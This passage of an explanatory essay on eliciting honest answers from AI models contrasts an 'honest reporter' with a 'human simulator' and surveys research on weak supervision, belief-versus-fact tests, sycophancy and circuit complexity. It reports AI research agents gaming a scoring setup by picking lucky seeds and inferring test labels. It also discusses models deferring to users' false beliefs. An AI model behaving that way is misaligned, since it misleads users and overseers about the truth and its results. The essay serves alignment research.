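Supervisor B is less accurate but produces the better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point for students that learn from several supervisors. Only the part of the error that the student's learning method passes on affects the student, so weighting supervisors by accuracy can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. The size and overlap of the supervisors' errors aren't enough to predict the student's error.

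In the table, the student's improvement equals the error from wiggles, which is also the amount by which the student fails to fit its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes similar earlier results, in which students improve when they can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and improve more when the misfit is larger. It adds that much of this theory is abstract and typically doesn't guarantee that practical training methods, such as gradient descent, achieve the improvement.

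A penalty on size works similarly to the restriction to straight lines. It filters out errors that take many bits or gates to reproduce, but not those with a short description. The labeler's mistake about the fake screen may get through, since "answer from the picture" can be short. If the reporter can reuse a model of the labeler, even a complicated set of human errors has a short description.

How much a student gains from training depends on how it differs from its supervisor, as well as on accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training with a supervisor that has 70%. Its experiments test whether a pair's similarity before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites them as evidence that the gain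 depends on how the two models complement each other, not only on their accuracy. People and a network trained on human writing may share many misconceptions, and where they do, neither can correct the other.

### Choosing which labels to trust

A simple remedy is to keep only the labels the supervisor was confident about. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the most confident 5% to 20% in each class. This filtering helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped being useful once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Filtering by confidence can't remove errors the supervisor is sure of, which are the kind a fake screen produces.

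In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) got much better results by using the supervisor's internal activations to select training labels. They trained a small network on questions with known answers from one benchmark to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They then applied the network to other benchmarks with the same multiple-choice format and trained students on the labels with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

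| What the student trained on | OLMo2 student (13 billion parameters) | Qwen3 student (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust network | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The supervisors were much smaller models from the same families, with accuracies of 43.1% and 52.6%. Filtering their labels by confidence gave almost the same results as choosing labels at random, while filtering with the trust network came close to training on correct labels. On these benchmarks, about 98% of the labels the network selected from the Qwen3 supervisor were correct.

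The method transfers poorly between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires the supervisor's activations, which developers don't have for a human labeler. Even a perfect filter would only remove the reward for copying mistakes. Which circuit the model learns would then depend on size, speed and whatever else training favours.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) replaces doubtful labels instead of discarding them. When a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's. The student can therefore learn from questions the supervisor gets wrong, as long as its own answer reflects what it knows rather than what it expects people to say.

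### Modelling the supervisor's errors

Developers can also estimate the supervisor's errors and correct for them, a practical approach related to truth plus exceptions. AI agents found one such method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a half-billion-parameter one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026). The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents recovered 97% within five days.

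The correcting method, which recovered 78%, starts from the student's own opinion before training. It then estimates how often the supervisor mislabels examples of each kind, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better and the supervisor's label says B. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability of A is

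(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 17%. The student trains on these corrected probabilities. The method then repeats the estimate twice, using the trained student's predictions.

The student can predict the supervisor's mistakes without having to repeat them, because this method keeps the supposed true answer separate from the label. How well this works depends on the student's initial opinion. If that opinion already reflects what people would say, the method treats the human answer as the truth and any departure from it as the supervisor's error.

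The headline result needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them chose lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Their best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, but another strong one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and Wen and colleagues suspected they had not found the right way to elicit those preferences.

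## Understanding what the questioner means without adopting their beliefs

Even a reporter that copies none of the labeler's mistakes has to know something about the person asking. Suppose a security officer asks "Did anyone enter the data center?" the morning after an alarm. The officer is asking about intruders and doesn't need to hear about the technician who came to change a disk. A fire inspector who uses the same words during an evacuation needs to hear about everyone.

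Answering a question involves three steps: interpreting what the questioner is asking, evaluating what is true, and selecting which truth to state and how to word it. Interpretation and selection depend on the questioner's situation, vocabulary and aims, but evaluation should depend on the information in the predictor's state. The human simulator goes wrong by evaluating with a person's beliefs instead of that information.

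The formulas in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* combine interpretation and selection in the function Answer, which both reporters share. One of Christiano's examples shows how much Answer has to do. It might respond to "Is there a cat in the room?" with "there was until recently, but it probably left just now". A plain "no" would also be true, but the longer answer is more useful to someone looking for the cat.

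### From words to meanings

Let w be the words of a yes/no question, u the available information about the questioner, and m a possible meaning. Interpretation produces a probability P(m | w, u) for each meaning. Let A(m) be the probability of "yes" under meaning m according to the predictor's state, and B(m) the probability according to the questioner's beliefs. The two reporters then give "yes" these probabilities:

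honest reporter: the sum over m of P(m | w, u) · A(m)

human simulator: the sum over m of P(m | w, u) · B(m)

Both reporters need a model of what the questioner means, P(m | w, u), so having one doesn't distinguish them. They differ only in A and B.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how people get from words to meanings in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and follows certain maxims. The maxim of quality is to avoid saying anything you believe is false or lack evidence for. The others are to give as much information as the listener needs, be relevant, and be clear. A cooperative speaker therefore uses the listener's beliefs and aims to decide what is worth saying, but their own beliefs to decide what is true.

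The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. A listener imagines a speaker who chooses words by how well a literal-minded listener would understand them, then uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant.

Suppose the officer's question about the data center could be about intruders only or about all people. "Anyone" fits both meanings, while "anyone at all" fits only the second. Because of the alarm, the listener starts out 80% sure that the officer means intruders.

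1. A literal-minded listener who hears "anyone" stays at 80% for intruders and 20% for all people. One who hears "anyone at all" is certain that the question concerns all people.
2. A speaker who means all people chooses between the phrases in proportion to their chance of being understood, 0.2 and 1. This speaker says "anyone" one time in six. A speaker who means intruders always says "anyone".
3. For a listener who hears "anyone", the probability of intruders is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1/6) = 96%.

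When the fire inspector asks, the listener might start with a 20% probability that the question means intruders. The same calculation raises this to 36%, so "all people" remains the likelier meaning.

The officer's beliefs about what happened in the data center affect this calculation only when B replaces A. Suppose the predictor's state gives a 90% chance that an intruder entered and a 99% chance that somebody did, while the officer would put those chances at 2% and 5%. The honest reporter gives "yes" a probability of 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.99, or about 90%. The human simulator gives it 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 2%.

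A questioner's beliefs can help with interpretation even when they are false. If the officer asks whether "the guard who came at nine" is still inside, and the guard came at ten, knowing about the mistake helps identify which guard the officer means. Beliefs can also be evidence about the facts, since an officer who watched the door all night may have information that the predictor lacks. The failure at issue occurs only when the reporter lets the questioner's belief override a correct answer that the predictor's state already contains.

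### Four answerers at the data center

Suppose the officer asks "Did anyone enter the data center?", using "anyone" to mean intruders, and believes that none came. On a quiet night, only the technician enters. On the night of a break-in, an intruder also enters and removes every trace from the surveillance logs. The table compares four ways of answering the question.

| Answerer | Quiet night | Night of the break-in |
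|---|---|---|
| Literal answerer, which counts every person | Yes | Yes |
| Human simulator | No | No |
| Selective answerer, which states only truths that fit the officer's beliefs | No | "The logs show no intruder." |
| Honest reporter that models what the officer means | No | "Yes, and the intruder altered the logs." |

The literal answerer says "yes" whenever a technician has come, with or without an intruder, so the officer learns nothing about intruders from it. A test needs both nights, because the night of the break-in alone wouldn't reveal this fault, and the quiet night alone wouldn't distinguish the human simulator from the honest reporter.

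The selective answerer interprets and evaluates the question correctly, but its true statement leaves the officer with a false belief. If the officer then asks "Did anyone alter the logs?", the selective answerer has to admit that someone did or visibly avoid the question. The human simulator would say "no" again. Follow-up questions therefore work against misleading truths, if the officer thinks to ask them.

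Speaking in the questioner's terms also limits what an honest reporter can convey. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI's model of the world includes bacteria but the person has no such concept, so the translation conveys only that Alice is sick. He worried that a plan might involve tiny machines capable of overpowering people while an honest reporter, using the person's concepts, said that people were in control.

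On reflection, Christiano thought this was probably not a serious problem by itself. He argued that events people can't understand matter to them only through consequences they can understand, which an honest reporter could describe. This argument requires the AI to have worked out those consequences, and Christiano said he was uncertain about his answer.

### Does honesty pick out one answer?

The formula for the honest reporter works best for closed questions, which leave the answerer little to select. Spärck Jones (2003), in *Is question answering a rational task?*, gave the example "Who is John Sulston?" Correct answers include a former director of the Sanger Institute, a winner of the 2002 Nobel Prize in medicine, and the man behind the nematode genome. She saw no way to choose among them without knowing the context. Public evaluations of question-answering systems got around such problems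 by accepting an assessor's decision. They treated the Taj Mahal as being in Agra, for example, although there is also one in Atlantic City.

Readers raised similar objections to Christiano's and Hubinger's proposals in 2021. In the comments on Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, one reader doubted that any answer is "real" apart from its usefulness to people, which would make every answer a human answer. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but that it clearly differs from imitation because people can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, someone enters a data center, takes control of the drives holding the surveillance logs and erases the evidence, and the model reports that no one entered.

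The reader answered that "no one entered" could be reasonable if the only visitor was authorized. That concerns what the statement means, whereas Christiano's example concerns how the reporter judges whether it is true. A reporter can take "no one" to mean "no intruder" and still be wrong about whether an intruder entered.

A reader of Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* raised a stronger objection. The proposal under discussion requires an honest head and a human simulator to agree on the training questions. An open-ended question, such as how to design a chair, has a huge number of honest answers, and the honest head would have to choose the one a person would give. The reader thought this would take something equivalent to predicting the person.

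Hubinger suggested training only on narrow questions on which the two heads always agree. Once developers were confident they had the honest head, they could rely on it to generalize to open questions. The reader replied that deciding what is true and deciding which truth to state are different skills, and that learning one doesn't guarantee learning the other. Physical laws constrain facts so tightly that a model can generalize from sparse data, but the reader saw nothing comparable for human preferences.

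Christiano proposed loosening the requirement so that the simulator would only have to rate the honest head's answers as plausible, and training would penalize only clearly worse answers. He thought that developers with a "raw" ability to get closed questions answered could use it to handle most questions about what is useful or tacitly assumed. For example, AI systems could debate which of two answers is better, and the honest reporter could check their factual claims. He expected other problems to make this family of approaches fail before the problem of choosing among true answers did.

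The reader objected that a debate only moves the problem to the judge. "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" is a closed question, but judging it in general requires a full model of human values. Training could then produce a judge that predicts human judgments instead of judging honestly.

The objection shows that selection requires a detailed model of the questioner, but not that evaluation has to use the questioner's beliefs. If an honest reporter has checked every statement the selector can choose from, a selector that only predicts what people would choose can mislead by omission, like the selective answerer, but can't state a falsehood. The objection is harder to rebut when the question has no answer apart from people's judgment, because an honest reporter then has nothing to check.

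Open-ended questions could also affect which circuit is smaller. The honest reporter and the simulator both need to model the questioner's aims to answer them, so this requirement alone favors neither. But a circuit that already models what a person wants and how they speak may need few extra gates to model what they believe. If so, the simulator would become smaller relative to the honest reporter as questions become more open-ended.

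### The exact words of an answer

When the training labels are free text, a reporter also has to predict the labeler's wording. Suppose each answer has 16 equally good wordings. A reporter that doesn't model the labeler's habits gives each a probability of 1/16 and loses four bits per label. If a model of the labeler's style narrows the choice to two wordings, the loss falls to one bit. That saves three bits per label, so 3,000 labels offset the length of a 9,000-bit style model, even if every label is true. With yes/no questions and 1% wrong labels, offsetting the same number of bits took about 111,000 labels.

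This calculation favors a model of how the labeler writes, which an honest reporter can include without using the labeler's beliefs. The danger, again, is that adding those beliefs then takes less extra size or computation. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions avoid the pressure to model the labeler's writing because they fix the wording of the answer.

### Questions about the questioner

The correct answer to some questions depends on what the questioner believes. If the vault's owner asks "Do I believe the diamond is safe?", an honest reporter must work out what the owner believes. If a perfect fake screen hides a theft, the answer is "yes", even though the answer to "Is the diamond safe?" is "no". A general-purpose reporter therefore needs a model of the questioner's beliefs but should use it only when the question requires it.

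Even then, it may be unclear which version of the person counts. The reader of Hubinger's post noted that nobody would trust Alice's answers if someone were blackmailing her, but saw no clear point at which fear, mild anxiety or unusual optimism would stop her answer from being the right one. Which version counts matters for a question like "Would I enjoy this job?" but hardly matters for one about the data center.

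A human simulator can be seen as giving an honest answer to the wrong question. It treats "Is the diamond safe?" as "What would you say if someone asked you whether the diamond is safe?" Training questions could encourage this reading. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021), distinguish questions asked to get information from questions asked to test the answerer. A quizmaster already has an answer, so a contestant does well by matching it. Someone looking for information gains nothing from an answer that repeats what they already believe.

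By this distinction, the labeled questions used to train a reporter are tests, because the labeler supplies the answers. The vault's owner later asks questions to learn the answers. A reporter that has learned to match the tester's answer misinterprets the owner's questions, even if it handled every training question correctly.

### Testing belief against fact

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models distinguish these two kinds of question. They gave 15 models 13 tasks about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, a person states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when X was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the question was about someone else's false belief, they were right 80.7% of the time.

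A larger version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...*, the most recent of these models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. They still had difficulty with false statements that began with "I believe that".

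In these mistakes, the models answered a question about a person's belief with a fact about the world. A human simulator makes the opposite mistake, answering a question about the world with what a person believes.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) investigated the cause with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The five largest models scored at least 73% when the person claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident. At 100% confidence, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

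The models' written reasoning suggests that they often misread the task. In 43% of the sampled cases, they mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers that followed such checks were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other answers. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions to test whether fact-checking caused the errors. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

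| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| No instruction about fact-checking | 48.3% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

One sentence of instruction therefore removed more than half of the errors, so the models could report the belief but had often been answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim during answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognizing the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects. The study did not include closed frontier models.

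*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) includes a harder test, in which one character has a false belief about a color, a second character knows the truth, and the model has to say what the second thinks the first believes. Models without instruction training failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, giving the true color instead of the false one. Instruction-trained models passed at about 7 billion parameters and above, and frontier models made no errors.

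Success on such tests can still depend on wording. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) followed two families of open models through training. Verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character's belief was true. Some apparent skill at separating belief from fact may therefore be a response to particular verbs.

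### Questions that assume something false

People often build a belief into a question without stating it. "How old is the king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. A listener who treats a presupposition as true is accommodating it. Spärck Jones described the same problem in early database systems. If someone asks how many students took a course in a year when nobody taught it, "none" is a poor answer because it doesn't correct the assumption that the course was taught.

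*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) compared direct and loaded questions about the same facts, the recorded positions of German political parties. A direct question asked whether a party supports a policy, while a loaded one might ask whether voters resented the party's opposition to a policy it actually supports.

GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. When asked loaded questions, it rejected the false assumption in 38.1% of its responses, went along with it in 41.4% and gave an imprecise answer in the rest. Even when it had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false assumption on all three attempts only 53% of the time.

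That last result comes closest to the contrast between the two reporters, because the model had given the right answer when asked directly. But it doesn't show that the model evaluated the loaded question using the questioner's beliefs. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may copy people's habit of avoiding open disagreement, which would be a failure of selection. The lower accuracy on direct questions that require a "no" fits this explanation.

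Newer models that reason before answering do somewhat better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral inquiry to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

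The highest figures are hard to interpret because a person who demands an article supporting a claim has asked for one-sided writing, and a model that supplies it may have understood the request. Invented evidence is harder to excuse. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims and found fabricated evidence in about 12%, almost all of it in response to requests for one-sided writing.

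*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined what happens after a model notices the mistake. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on 2,685 false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on the statement or a professor asked for papers about it. The models objected in 65.3% of their responses to the students and professors, and 29.4% of all these responses both objected to the statement and affirmed it. Most models objected less often than when asked directly whether the statement was true, and they objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

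A model's objection to a false statement often didn't correct the reader's belief. In an experiment, 300 people rated statements before and after reading a model's response. English speakers who read an explicit refutation rated the false statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time afterward, compared with 28.7% for those who read indirect objections. Results were similar for German speakers but not for Chinese speakers. The responses averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. The model evaluated the statement correctly, but its choice of content and wording left many readers with the false belief.

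Starting a model's output with "Wait a minute" made objections more common. For some models in English, objections became as common as when the models were asked directly, so the information was available to these models even when their usual answers left it out. The phrase also led to some objections to true statements.

### Questions with more than one meaning

Models also tend to answer ambiguous questions without mentioning the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when asked the question itself, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of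 the time.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Part of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. Giving the models relevant passages improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask what the person meant.

The answerer's own knowledge can also distort interpretation. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes questions that fit two films, where one model has information about both and another about only one. The second model may assume the question is about the film it has information on, even if the questioner meant the other. This mistake comes from the model's limited knowledge, not the questioner's beliefs, and a more accurate representation of the questioner could help prevent it.

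In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to list the possible meanings of a request and answer each one. If someone asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The model outputs each reading with its own database query.

Saparina and Lapata rewarded the model on ambiguous requests for the share of valid answers it found, so finding one of two earned 1/2. On clear requests, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so giving three answers when only one was right earned 1/3. This discouraged the model from inventing ambiguities. The training data contained only correct answers, with no written interpretations. The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the methods the researchers compared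 it with, and human evaluators found its interpretations meaningful.

In the database task, the query expresses what the user means and the database determines the answer. The user's beliefs about which films exist can't affect the result once the model has written the query. A reporter in the vault would have to treat the predictor's state as the database. That state has no ready-made query language, so the reporter would first have to learn to translate between the questioner's terms and the predictor's.

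## What training selects and what trained models contain

Training would have to find that translation, but it doesn't search for the smallest circuit that performs it. Developers choose a network's size in advance, and gradient descent then adjusts its parameters. Arguments about minimal circuits apply to the trained network only if training favours circuits similar to minimal ones. They also assume that someone could find a minimal circuit, or at least recognise one.

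### The minimum circuit size problem

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the standard form of the search for small circuits, the minimum circuit size problem. The input is a number s and a truth table, which lists a function's output for every possible input. The problem is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the function. A yes/no question about a 1,000-bit state has 2^1,000 possible inputs, so nobody could write out its truth table.

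Training is closer to the partial version of the problem, whose input is a number s and a set of labelled examples. The task is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates labels every example correctly. The circuit may give any output on other inputs, so both the honest reporter and the human simulator can qualify.

Checking a proposed circuit is quick because it only requires running the circuit on each example. Finding one can be much harder, since 100 gates can be wired to 100 inputs in more than 2^1,800 ways. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

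The partial version and the version for circuits with several outputs are both NP-hard if the conversion from other problems may use random choices, according to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025). Whether the problem is NP-hard for a full truth table and a single output was still open in late 2025. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, traces that question to Leonid Levin's founding work on NP-completeness in the 1970s and proves hardness for a variant in which circuits can consult a random function.

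Developers might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. In *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, Mazor and Pass (2024) studied a version of the problem that only requires telling functions with small circuits apart from functions that need much larger ones. They proved that, under some cryptographic assumptions, this version is not NP-complete when conversions between problems must also convert their solutions. This doesn't show that the problem is easy, but evidence of its difficulty may have to come from cryptography, like the link to one-way functions described earlier.

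In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. The first hardness proof for the partial circuit problem assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer shows that the problem is hard, but the later proof with random choices doesn't depend on it.

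The new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open. In early December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP are surely different but that a proof is unlikely within a lifetime. As of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results, had 40 headings in theoretical computer science, none on the minimum circuit size problem. The difficulty of that problem is therefore still well supported but unproven.

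NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so the smallest circuit for a particular set of vault questions might be easy to find. Developers would then need a way to know they had found it.

### Proving that nothing smaller exists

Proving that the smallest reporter is honest would require proving that every dishonest circuit that fits the labels is larger. Complexity theorists call such a result a lower bound, and they have very few strong ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, but his counting argument doesn't identify any of them. For decades, the best bounds for specific functions in NP were small multiples of n.

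In November 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) stated that nobody had yet proved a bound growing faster than n for any function in NP. That month, an OpenAI model proved one in a paper on matrix multiplication. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the bound is n times a power of log n and concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list differ. OpenAI had not pointed out the result, but Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed it while reading the paper.

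These bounds are far smaller than a realistic reporter. For a circuit that reads 1,000 bits, a bound of 5n rules out anything below 5,000 gates, which doesn't help compare two reporters of several hundred thousand gates each. The arguments about reporters instead rely on size estimates for particular designs of an honest reporter and a human simulator, but a cleverer version of either could be much smaller than its estimate.

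### What a short fit guarantees

A small model that fits the data does come with one guarantee, even if it isn't the smallest. Suppose training chooses among models that each take at most ℓ bits to describe, and the chosen model agrees with m randomly drawn examples, all with correct labels. Goldberg and colleagues give the classic result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases if

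m ≥ (ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A bad model rarely agrees with many examples by chance, and the number of short models that could is limited. In Christiano's example, reaching a 1% error rate with 99% confidence takes about 694,000 labels for the 10,000-bit translation and about 70,000 for the 1,000-bit pointer to the labeler's answers. Both figures hold only if the world model is fixed beforehand, so that its bits don't count.

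The guarantee covers new cases drawn the same way as the training cases. If that process never produces perfect fake screens, the human simulator fully meets the guarantee even though it is wrong about every such screen.

### What gradient descent favours

A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does the same amount of computation for a token (a word or piece of a word) whatever the question. If it has 80 layers, an answer that is ready after 10 of them still passes through the other 70. The training loss depends only on the output, so finishing early does not directly lower it.

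Speed can still matter indirectly. A network has a limited number of layers and neurons, so an answering method that uses fewer of them leaves more for other predictions. Within a single token, the network also can't carry out a deliberation that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow. These constraints are much weaker than a penalty on every gate. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith counted the extra reasoning that a deceiver has to do as a consideration against training producing deceivers, though not a decisive one.

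Training does charge for large weights. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks all the weights a little at each step, with much the same effect as a penalty on the sum of their squares. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, worked out what such a penalty measures in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers over and over until it halts. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. If the weights have a fixed precision, the smallest total weight with which the network can compute the function, in suitable units, is approximately

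K / log₂ K.

The logarithm comes from counting the bits a nonzero weight can hold. Its value holds only a few, but its position among all possible connections holds more, on the order of the logarithm of the number of weights. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives roughly 52,000 units.

Running time doesn't appear in this formula, because a loop can run for any number of steps on the same weights. At its best, weight decay on a looped network therefore acts like a simplicity prior, which in Christiano's analysis favours a human simulator that can reuse the predictor's model of people. Musat also describes a closely related 2025 theorem by Jacot about ResNets, which have a fixed stack of layers and no loop. The theorem relates the smallest weight norm, by bounds from above and below, to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function.

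The same penalty can favour short programs in one architecture and small circuits in another. A language model has features of both, because it produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers but runs a loop when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. The penalty therefore creates something like a preference for simplicity under a limit on computation.

Neither theorem is precise enough to settle which reporter wins. For a trillion-bit world model, Christiano's two reporters differ by 9,000 bits, which changes K / log₂ K by about 220 units out of 25 billion. Musat's theorem shows only that the ratio between the two sides approaches one as K grows, so the terms it leaves out could easily be larger than 220. It also describes the best possible network, and gradient descent may stop at a worse one. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that the match with the simplicity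 prior fails for the whole range of networks that the usual assumptions about random weights would produce.

In experiments, researchers have drawn networks' parameters at random and found that simple functions appear far more often than complicated ones, with a probability that tracks 2^(−K̃). Here K̃ is a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) disputes that this finding shows networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Any computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so it has some simplicity bias.

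That objection matters a good deal for question answering because K̃ depends on a function's outputs, not on how a network computes them. On the training questions, the honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers, so K̃ is identical too. It can differ only when cases where the labeler would be fooled are included, and there it would depend on which pattern of answers is more repetitive, which has little to do with the length of a translation or the size of a human model.

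### A price on written reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the main case in which training can put a direct price on computation. Developers may subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, so that the model is rewarded for

(score for the answer) − λ · (number of tokens).

The table uses invented numbers for three ways of answering, with λ = 0.0001 and a score of 1 for matching the label.

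| Method | Tokens | Share of labels matched | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the view the user has stated | 200 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Work out the true answer | 2,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Reason through what the labeler would say | 5,000 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Without the penalty, simulating the labeler gets the highest reward. With the penalty, the shortcut gets the highest reward, ahead of the honest method. A smaller λ of 0.00005 would put the honest method first, at 0.85 against 0.79 and 0.74 for the other two. The penalty also applies only to tokens the model writes, so a simulation that fits inside the layers is not penalized.

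Evidence about how length penalties affect honesty is indirect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a statistical association between response length and sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user at the expense of the truth. It also cites evidence that reasoning grows longer during reinforcement learning as models explore more alternatives, and that a naive length penalty worsens their performance. Isolating the penalty's effect on honesty would require training copies of the same model with and without it. An association across responses can't replace that comparison, because raters' preferences may encourage both length and sycophancy.

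The same paper reports that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. Hedges and caveats also take tokens, so combining a length penalty with such ratings could have the side effect of pushing a model to leave out warranted caveats.

A penalty on reasoning can reduce sycophancy only if the reasoning is related to the sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the reasoning and final answers of models that handle both images and text, and labelled each as sycophantic or not. The two labels nearly always agreed, with an average gap of 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% when the user kept up the pressure. The largest exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave a correct answer after sycophantic reasoning in 3.30% of single exchanges. Under repeated pressure this fell to 0.84%, because many of those answers became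 sycophantic too.

In these models, then, deference usually shows in the written steps. Shorter reasoning wouldn't necessarily contain less of it, because accepting a user's claim can take fewer words than checking it.

### Small circuits cut out of trained networks

Researchers have begun to extract circuits small enough to read in full. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

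They then looked for the part of the network that performs a given task. Each of the 20 tasks was to choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers switched off as many of the network's units as they could by freezing them at their average activity. To choose which units to keep, they ran a second round of training on the already trained network, again minimising a loss plus a penalty, in this case task error plus circuit size.

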